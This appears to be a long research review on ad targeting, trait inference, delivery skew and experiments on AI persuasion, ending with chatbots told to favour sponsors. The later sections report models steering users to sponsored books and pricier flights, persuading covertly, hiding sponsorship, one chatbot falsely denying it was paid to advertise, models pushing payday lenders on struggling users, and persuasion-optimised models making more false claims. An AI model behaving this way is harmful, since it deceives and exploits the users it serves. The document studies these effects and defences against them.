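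Better models inferred some traits more accurately, but not others. Chen and colleagues gave several models and six human judges the same 100 browsing sessions. Accuracy on gender rose from 60% with GPT-4o to 76% with GPT-5, about the same as the humans' 74%. On party preference, GPT-4o scored 26%, GPT-5 25% and the humans 25%. A short run of ads may not contain much information about politics.

In 2022 Meta removed the options that let advertisers target people by their political beliefs, religion, sexual orientation or interest in health causes. Chen and colleagues argue that ads can still leak such traits to outsiders, such as the maker of a browser extension that reads the page. Their weak result on party preference gives this argument only limited support. The results on age and gender are firmer and imply that the ad system had sorted people by those traits. Advertisers do some of this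 sorting openly, by choosing an audience.

### Sorting without naming a trait

The ad delivery system also sorts people, without labelling them. Suppose a shop advertises hiking boots to all adults, and the first few clicks come mostly from people who watch videos about mountains. The system then shows the ad to more people who watch such videos. If most of them are men, the ad goes mostly to men, even though neither the shop nor the platform chose men as a target.

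For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads with very inclusive targeting. The ads still reached skewed audiences, and both their content and the size of their budgets contributed to the skew. The bodybuilding ads, for instance, reached an audience that was over 80% male, as Corpus and Koenecke recount.

Competition among advertisers also causes this skew, alongside predicted interest. When many advertisers want to reach women, showing an ad to a woman costs more, so a system designed to get results cheaply shows the ad to men instead, even if nobody thinks women are less interested. Corpus and Koenecke cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology jobs, meant for everyone, went disproportionately to men for this reason.

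An ad system that learns from people's responses can reach much the same people even if the advertiser can't select them by trait, which weakens rules that only restrict trait selection. This sorting is not persuasion in itself, and much of it is what a reasonable advertiser would want. For example, more men than women may want to see bodybuilding ads.

### Correcting the skew

Ads for housing, jobs and credit are where skew can amount to illegal discrimination. After the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Meta of allowing it, Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula:

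**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|**

If men make up half of the eligible audience and 62% of the actual audience, the variance is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12 percentage points. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta has to keep the variance below 10% by gender for 91.7% of ads and by race for 81%. An ad whose eligible audience is half men can therefore go 59% to men and still meet the gender limit.

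To remedy the sorting of people by race, even when race isn't named, Meta needs to know which users belong to which group. It doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from their surname and zip code.

Corpus and Koenecke worked on a similar problem with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024 its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Separate campaigns for men and women would have missed the many users whom Google labels "unknown" and doesn't let advertisers target directly. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out would have defeated the purpose. Corpus and Koenecke divided the budget in a way that included them and reduced the skew, at a cost between those of ignoring gender and targeting strictly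 by it.

Showing an ad to a more balanced audience costs more because the skewed audience was the cheapest source of clicks. Using Meta's system also raises an advertiser's costs significantly, according to research that Corpus and Koenecke cite. A public agency may accept the extra cost, but a shoe shop has no reason to, and neither does a platform unless a law or settlement requires it.

### Cheap phones and big discounts

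TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, a rough guide to income. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 24 automated accounts on phones at three prices, with the same mix of ages and male and female names at each price.

| Phone | Price | Ad load | Median discount in ads | Median price in ads |
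| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 3a | $80 | 33.9% | 45% | $31.20 |
| Pixel 8 | $499 | 31.5% | 28.5% | $53.30 |
| Galaxy S26+ | $924 | 29.1% | 20% | $50.37 |

Accounts on the cheapest phone saw the most ads, similar to the finding that ChatGPT showed more ads to accounts from poorer neighbourhoods. But the effect of phone price on the number of ads was not statistically significant. The advertised discounts differed more between phones, though a larger discount doesn't mean a better deal, because many ads didn't give the product's price. Sabri and colleagues also used only one model of phone at each price, so the differences could partly reflect the phone's age or brand.

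Behaviour had a clearer effect than phone price. In a separate test with 32 accounts, accounts that only scrolled had an ad load of 25.7%, compared with 30.8% for those that liked videos and 35.2% for those that shared them. The kinds of ads shown mostly matched the videos an account had interacted with and differed little between phones, except that the cheapest phone got fewer travel ads. These results suggest that TikTok's system relies more on users' behaviour than on income inferred from their phones.

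### From knowing to persuading

Inferring someone's traits correctly doesn't by itself make an ad more persuasive. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance ads could emphasise security to anxious people and potential threats to calm ones, but they tested only the trait predictions. Experiments with personality-matched ads are needed to show whether such tailoring works, and errors in inferring traits reduce any gain from it.

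Suppose a company has one ad for extraverts and another for introverts. Each persuades 1.2% of the people it suits and 0.8% of the others. If the company knew everyone's personality, it would sell to 1.2% of people, a fifth more than the 1.0% it would get by choosing ads at random. If it puts only 61% of people in the correct half, as it would with a typical correlation of 0.35, it sells to 0.61 × 1.2% + 0.39 × 0.8%, or 1.04%, and loses more than three-quarters of the possible gain.

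A delivery system that learns from clicks and sales can avoid much of this loss because it can learn which ad works on people with similar histories without estimating their personalities. Skewed delivery shows that such systems sort people effectively, but not whether the ads changed anyone's mind or just reached people who were going to buy anyway.

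## Persuasion experiments: does tailoring a message make it work better?

An AI-written message might change someone's mind because it is well written, because it is tailored to the reader, or because the reader can discuss it with the AI. Only tailoring depends on the personal data that ad platforms collect. Some of the best-known experiments don't separate the effect of tailoring from the effects of good writing or conversation, so they can make personal data look more powerful than it is.

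### Can AI write persuasively at all?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies in which 17,422 people faced either an AI or a human persuader. On average, the AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a lot between studies, and differences in model, topic and format seemed to account for much of the variation.

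The average probably understates what current models can do, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and three of the seven studies tested only GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In a newer paper on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written messages outperformed human-written ones. AI can be useful to an advertiser even without outperforming human writers, because it costs much less.

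Only one of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis gave the AI personal information about its audience, so it can't say whether tailoring helps.

### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from real ads. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three campaigns on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. In a database of people who had taken a personality test, they found Likes that were typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as "Stargate". They then aimed ads at people associated with those Likes.

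The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer and reached about 3.1 million women in a week. Each audience saw ads written for either extraverts or introverts. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Both audiences bought more after seeing ads that matched their personality. Overall, matched ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, 54% more than the 9.8 from mismatched ads. That is only about five extra purchases per 100,000 women, but it mattered to the retailer. Going by the reported cost per purchase, the retailer spent about £1,920 on each type of ad and got 238 sales from the matched ads and 152 from the mismatched ones.

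A smaller campaign, for a crossword app, tailored ads to openness, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty. Matched ads produced 31% more installs than mismatched ones, and almost all of the difference came from people with low openness. The last campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that Matz and colleagues had found to be introverted. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", while the tailored one offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored ad got 15% more installs.

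This last comparison is closest to the choice most advertisers face, because they rarely choose between an ad that suits their audience and one written for the opposite personality.

### Did Facebook's system find the buyers?

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not shown the ads to people at random. Facebook steers each ad towards the people likely to respond to it, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different people within it. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this problem "divergent delivery".

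Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, so that 30 of every 100,000 regular beauty shoppers buy after seeing either one, as do 5 of every 100,000 other people. If regular beauty shoppers make up 40% of one ad's audience and 20% of the other's, the first ad will sell to 15 people per 100,000 and the second to 10. This is roughly the gap in the beauty campaign, but here it comes entirely from the mix of people who saw each ad, not from personality or persuasion.

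The beauty campaign's design partly guards against this. If extraverts bought more cosmetics in general, both sets of ads would have sold better to them, and they didn't. Facebook's system could explain the result only if it was better at finding buyers for the matched ads than for the mismatched ones. Both kinds of ad had the same click rate, 0.33%, so a system looking for likely clickers had no more success with the matched ads, though a system looking for buyers might have.

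The crossword campaign gives more reason for doubt, because its ads were delivered unevenly. Among people with low openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched ad only 8,926. This gap doesn't prove that the two ads reached different kinds of people.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original team agreed that optimisation can threaten the validity of such studies but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing who saw each ad and why. The same problem affects advertisers' own tests. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns that when marketers use a platform's tools to compare two ads, the platform doesn't assign people to them at random.

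If Eckles and his colleagues are right, the campaigns are evidence of good prediction, not of persuasion.

### AI-written ads for different personalities

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees what. But they usually measure opinions about an ad instead of purchases.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an imaginary phone. Some targeted people high in openness and others targeted people high in neuroticism, which includes a tendency to worry. When 400 Americans chose between these ads and human-written ones with the same targets, 51.1% picked an AI ad, so the AI ads did about as well as the human ones.

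Whether tailoring worked depended on the trait. After seeing the AI's openness ad, people high in openness rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The AI's neuroticism ad scored slightly lower with the anxious people it was written for (3.77) than with others (4.15), though this difference could be due to chance.

A second study used general persuasion principles instead of personality. Each of 800 people chose between a human-made ad and an AI-made ad for the same phone, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. The AI's advantage was largest for ads that cited experts (63%) or the phone's popularity (62.5%). It had almost no advantage for ads that stressed scarcity (51.5%), and some participants said they distrusted claims of urgency.

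The studies didn't compare general principles with tailoring, so they don't show that general principles work better. The second study also used much newer models, including GPT-5, and added AI-generated images. One of the researchers chose which AI ads to use. People may also prefer an ad without being more likely to buy the product.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 paper by Matz and others, describes an experiment in which people saw AI-written iPhone ads and said how much they would pay for the phone. When the ad was written for extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion. This is a large effect for a single ad, but participants didn't have to pay the price they named.

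### Tailored political messages

Political microtargeting can mean choosing the best existing ad for each voter or writing a new message for each one. Tappin and colleagues tested the first approach in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). More than 23,000 people either watched a video ad or read basic information about one of two policies, an immigration bill or a universal basic income. A model learned from their answers which ads worked best on which people. Over 5,000 new participants then saw a random ad, the ad with the best overall results, the ad the model picked for them, or only the basic information.

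The ads the model picked were up to 70% more effective than the best single ad. But targeting by one trait, such as party affiliation, was enough to get this advantage, and adding more traits didn't increase it. The gain also differed between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment with a less common type of campaign.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new 200-word message for each reader. The 8,587 American participants first gave details such as their age, job, religion and party. Some then read a message tailored to these details, some read one tailored to false details, some read a generic one, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how much more each group supported the message's position than the control group did.

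| Message | Increase in support (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real details | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false details | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Tailoring a message to nine details worked no better than tailoring it to one. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly stronger, at 11.9 points compared with 7.3 for the tailored one.

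Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument on an issue may be much the same for everyone, GPT-4's predictions of what different groups believe may be wrong, or its messages may rely on stereotypes of each group. They point out that better models or methods could still make tailoring work.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded that null results were to be expected when messages were tailored to simple demographic details, and that tailoring to psychological traits would be a better test. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes and are the details campaigns actually have.

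Studies of political ads matched to people's personalities tend to find a small advantage. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), about 2,850 people in Britain each rated the persuasiveness of ten ads. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), found that people still judged the matching ads more persuasive after a warning. If this holds for real ads, a label saying "this ad targets you" would do little to protect voters. However, neither study measured whether anyone changed their position.

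### Debating with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. The researchers recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation.

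People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with personal data than when they debated a human without it. This means that when the two opponents aren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 is more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/(1 + 1.812)).

That comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring, an increase in the odds of about 49% (1.812/1.219).

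Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6%. Converted in the same way as before, this means the version with personal data could beat the plain version between 49% and 69% of the time, so tailoring may have helped a lot or not at all.

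Even after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a paper from October, repeats the old reading that 81.2% is the gain over a persuader without personal data. The decision to personalise messages in that study was based on this figure.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments large enough to measure small effects. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with a position on the issue. The table shows how much different changes added to the AI's persuasive effect.

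| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 |

The 0.4-point effect of personal data is statistically distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6) but small compared with the other effects. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of using the data, and none added more than one point. In one, they gave the model the user's own explanation of their views. In another, they trained a second model to choose replies for people with particular traits.

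Conversation may be part of the reason. Even a chatbot with no data about a user hears their objections and can answer them, so it is already tailoring what it says. The 0.4 points measure what extra information adds to that. (Neither version of GPT-4o in the table had any special training to persuade.)

A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) reports that in other experiments, talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video ads typically do.

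The most persuasive chatbots made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model to score at least 12 possible replies for persuasiveness at each turn, then chose the highest-scoring one. This reduced accuracy by about two percentage points in open models.

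The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up increased its false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pushed to produce a lot of supporting evidence runs out of good evidence and starts using bad evidence. This is still a problem for a company that rewards persuasion, because its system could become less truthful without the company intending it.

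Combining the best methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The participants were paid, though most talked for longer than they had to. Outside a study, far fewer people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot trying to change their mind.

### Why the studies disagree about tailoring

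The measured benefit of tailoring depends a lot on what researchers compare tailored messages with. In the GPT-4 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly tailored messages were 55% more effective than wrongly tailored ones (4.83 points compared with 3.12) but 22% less effective than generic ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 55% is close to the 54% gain that Matz and colleagues found when they compared matched beauty ads with mismatched ones. When they compared a tailored ad with a company's ordinary one, the gain was 15%.

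Mismatched messages may do harm, which makes tailoring look better than it is when the two are compared. The charity experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* are consistent with this. Wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones beat generic appeals in only one of the two studies. Tailoring is therefore risky for an advertiser who often guesses people's traits wrong.

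The benefit of tailoring also depends on the subject. People buy cosmetics or download games for different reasons, so it makes sense to stress different benefits to different people. But on political issues, earlier research cited by Hackenburg and Margetts found that the same messages tend to move most groups in similar ways, which leaves less to gain from tailoring.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. People often rate a message as more persuasive when it suits them, but that doesn't mean the message changes what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, without consistently changing how much they gave to charity. The paper describes the results on tailoring as still divided.

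Averages could hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but mobilised some subgroups. An ad that discourages one group from voting could matter in a close election even if most people ignore it. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some effects by chance, so these results need to be replicated.

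How the system learns to tailor probably matters too. Tappin's team got its 70% gain from a model that used data on how thousands of people responded to each ad, whereas GPT-4 had only a list of traits to work from. Ad platforms also have response data, and far more of it. But Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on people's responses and traits, and gained less than one point. Learning from responses may help more when choosing between very different ads than between replies that all make the same case.

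### Selling influence to campaigns and governments

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made tailoring its main selling point. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. He said it held four or five thousand pieces of data on each of them and could use these to match political ads to personality. Some of the data came from a personality quiz on Facebook, which also collected information about the friends of people who took it. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

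Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, ended a long investigation of the company with a letter to Parliament in October 2020. She found that its methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology, and that its claims about how much data it held seemed exaggerated. Internal messages showed some staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions and worried about the gap between its marketing and the work it actually did. She also found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign. Her job was to enforce data protection law, so she didn't test whether the company's ads had changed any votes.

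Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook ad experiments, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting works as a tool of mass persuasion. He never worked for Cambridge Analytica. His experiments are some evidence that psychological targeting can sell cosmetics, but they don't show that Cambridge Analytica could use it to win support for political candidates.

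In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described a cache of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents outlined a system for collecting social media posts, building profiles of people, and using AI to write messages for realistic fake accounts to post. The company had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also described work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

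If the documents are genuine, they show that a company was building tools for tailored propaganda and saw a market for them. They are much weaker evidence that the tools worked, because internal documents and sales material describe what a company hopes to do, and nothing the researchers published from them measured whether a post changed anyone's opinion. A file on a member of Congress also doesn't show that anyone tried to influence that person.

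### Real effects or clients' belief in them?

Political clients get much worse feedback than online shops, which can count their sales within days. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether people bought a product and adjust its targeting, while reliable information about what voters think and how they vote is hard to get. An election gives a campaign one result with many causes, so people would judge a firm's targeting by whether its client won, even if the targeting had little effect on the result.

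Campaign staff can't rely on their instincts either. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that they tend to be younger and more political than the voters they need to win over, so they mistake what works on them for what works in general. He thinks people are also too easily drawn to the idea that microtargeting will make ads more persuasive.

Demand for very detailed profiles therefore probably depends more on people believing they work than on measured results. Tappin's experiment suggests that targeting can have an effect, but party affiliation alone was enough, and many campaigns already have that information. Kobi Hackenburg told the Oxford Internet Institute that consultancies and technology companies can add personality estimates and browsing records, but he doubted that this more intimate data would make messages much more persuasive. A government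 might still want the profiles for other reasons, since a file on a politician can be useful to an intelligence agency even if tailored messages don't persuade anyone.

Clients who buy targeting because they believe it works reward firms for collecting more data and making confident claims about it. Those who ran proper randomised tests would have less reason to pay for intimate data. The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests they would do better to pay for chatbots that engage people in conversation and make many factual claims, some of them false.

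## Shopping experiments: chatbots told to sell

Getting someone to pick one product over a similar one is probably easier than changing their political views, and it is closer to what most advertisers pay for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer such a choice. Two of them had also worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment.

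### Choosing an e-book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each of them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (After collecting the data, the team found it couldn't deliver e-books and paid people the price of their book instead.)

A fifth of the books that each person saw were secretly "sponsored". The researchers picked these at random, so they were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. There were five versions of the shop:

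- **Search placement.** An ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed five books at a time in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all five neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
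- **Labelled persuasion.** People also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chat user talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

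| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

If 20 of every 100 people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot persuaded about 41 of the other 80 to pick one. The five models didn't differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

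### Why placement did little

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The gap between the two placement versions was 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People could easily look at all five books in the chat, and the neutral descriptions gave them no reason to prefer the first.

The experiment probably understates what placement is worth to real advertisers. A search ad often puts a shop's product on a page where it would not otherwise have appeared. In the experiment, the sponsored books were already among the results, and sponsorship only moved them up.

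When the chatbots were told to persuade, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and nearly all of them used superlatives or emotional language. The descriptions were also 65 percentage points more likely to link the book to tastes the person had mentioned. As in the political conversations, the chatbots could tailor their pitch without an advertising profile. They rarely made outright false claims, but they often made claims about a book's reputation that nothing in the catalogue supported.

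The chatbots were also 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to books that weren't sponsored than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. These two tactics were the most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. If a chatbot added caveats to every rival book and to no sponsored one, the person was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it had treated them all alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the person's tastes. These correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were already easy to persuade.

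### What the labels missed

The label and warning together lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may have removed more than a third of the chatbot's effect or none of it.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. The chatbot's tactics may also explain the weak effect, because a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal that the chatbot has been unfair to the four unlabeled books. The chatbots didn't sell any less hard when labels were present, and they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

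Even with labels and a warning, only 39.9% of people said they had noticed bias. This figure could understate how many knew the chatbot was promoting products, because some of the others may have seen the labels but not considered open promotion a form of bias.

The chatbot was less persuasive when it concealed its aims, but its bias was harder to notice. It still won over about 21 of the 80 people who would otherwise have picked another book, half as many as the chatbot that didn't conceal its aims. The share who noticed bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the share in the placement versions, where the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

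### The book or a dollar

To test whether people valued the books they had chosen, the researchers offered to swap each one for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because people talked into a book they didn't want should have readily taken the money.

That reading is too generous to the chatbots. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every version more than 60% of people preferred a single dollar to the book. Most people evidently didn't care much which book they got, so the test could hardly have detected much harm. The sponsored books also came from the same relevant search results as the others, so people steered to one often got a book that suited them about as well. An advertiser with a worse product might pay more for this kind of steering.

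The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered participants the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. In the unlabelled persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, while 5 people switched the other way. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they may have been reacting more to the idea that a chatbot had manipulated them than to learning that the book was sponsored.

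People rated the overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuasive chatbot, and 3.85 with search. A company could not have told from satisfaction scores alone that its chatbot had started steering people.

### Ads inside ordinary answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers to everyday requests, such as a meal plan or a cover letter. The chatbot identified the conversation's topic and profiled the user from their messages. In place of an ad auction, it picked one of ten relevant brands at random. The 179 participants used a version based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for about half an hour. A third saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer.

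About half of the people shown the link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Most people in the ad groups noticed brands in the answers, but many thought the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular or trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than answers without ads.

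Their opinions changed when the researchers brought up advertising, and many called ads in answers manipulative or intrusive. One person complained that the chatbot had advertised the design tool Canva in their cover letter by saying they liked to use it. Another had asked the chatbot whether it was paid to advertise, and it had said no.

About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control ads by talking to the chatbot. That would help only those who realised they were seeing ads.

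The study is weaker evidence than the e-book experiment. Each combination of model and ad type was tested on only about 30 people, and the researchers measured opinions, not purchases. Their chatbot also advertised whenever it could, mentioning products almost eight times per conversation on average. A real service would probably advertise less often, which would annoy people less but also make the ads harder to spot.

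### When the operator only hints

The e-book chatbots were clearly told to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the company running them only suggests favouring sponsors. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

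To see what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, then fitted this equation to each model's answers:

**log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission in dollars**

Here α is the model's general tendency to promote the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

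A replication published in May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to around 90%. The model apparently followed the company's suggestion unless the user seemed unable to afford it, and how much the company would earn made little difference. Wu and colleagues instructed the models but didn't train them on revenue, so a model trained to earn commissions could behave quite differently.

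In another test, users had already chosen a flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative instead of just making the booking, and GPT-5.1 did so more than 90% of the time when it reasoned before answering. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it.

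The most worrying test involved a user in financial trouble. The models were told to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so at most 1% of the time.

Claude's refusal shows that a model can decline to promote a harmful sponsor even when its operator would prefer that it comply. But the same model was as effective as its rivals at selling e-books, perhaps because the instruction was firmer and a mediocre novel does little harm. Such refusals would protect people from the worst products but not from routine steering toward sponsored ones.

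### Asking for a comparison table

Users can sometimes undo this steering. In the replication, researchers tested ten models with public weights and two from OpenAI. They added a short request to the user's message for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table first, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's two.

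The table itself may account for little of the reduction. A different request, which told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight but didn't ask for a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Both requests gave the assistant a rule that the sponsored flight could not satisfy. Such a rule is easy to give when two flights are similar and one costs half as much, but it doesn't suit products such as novels, which people don't choose mainly on price. The test also gave the assistant both flights and their prices, whereas a real shopper may not know whether the assistant has left a cheaper option out of its table.

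Less precise requests worked less well. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser left sponsored recommendations at 20.1% for the ten models and 16.5% for OpenAI's.

The operator's instructions can also reduce steering, though less reliably. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its steering rate from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first.

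The replication confirmed the payday-loan result. OpenAI's two models mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers searched for keywords, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted as a mention, but they estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. They didn't test their protective requests in the payday-loan trials, and someone desperate for money may be less likely to think to make one.

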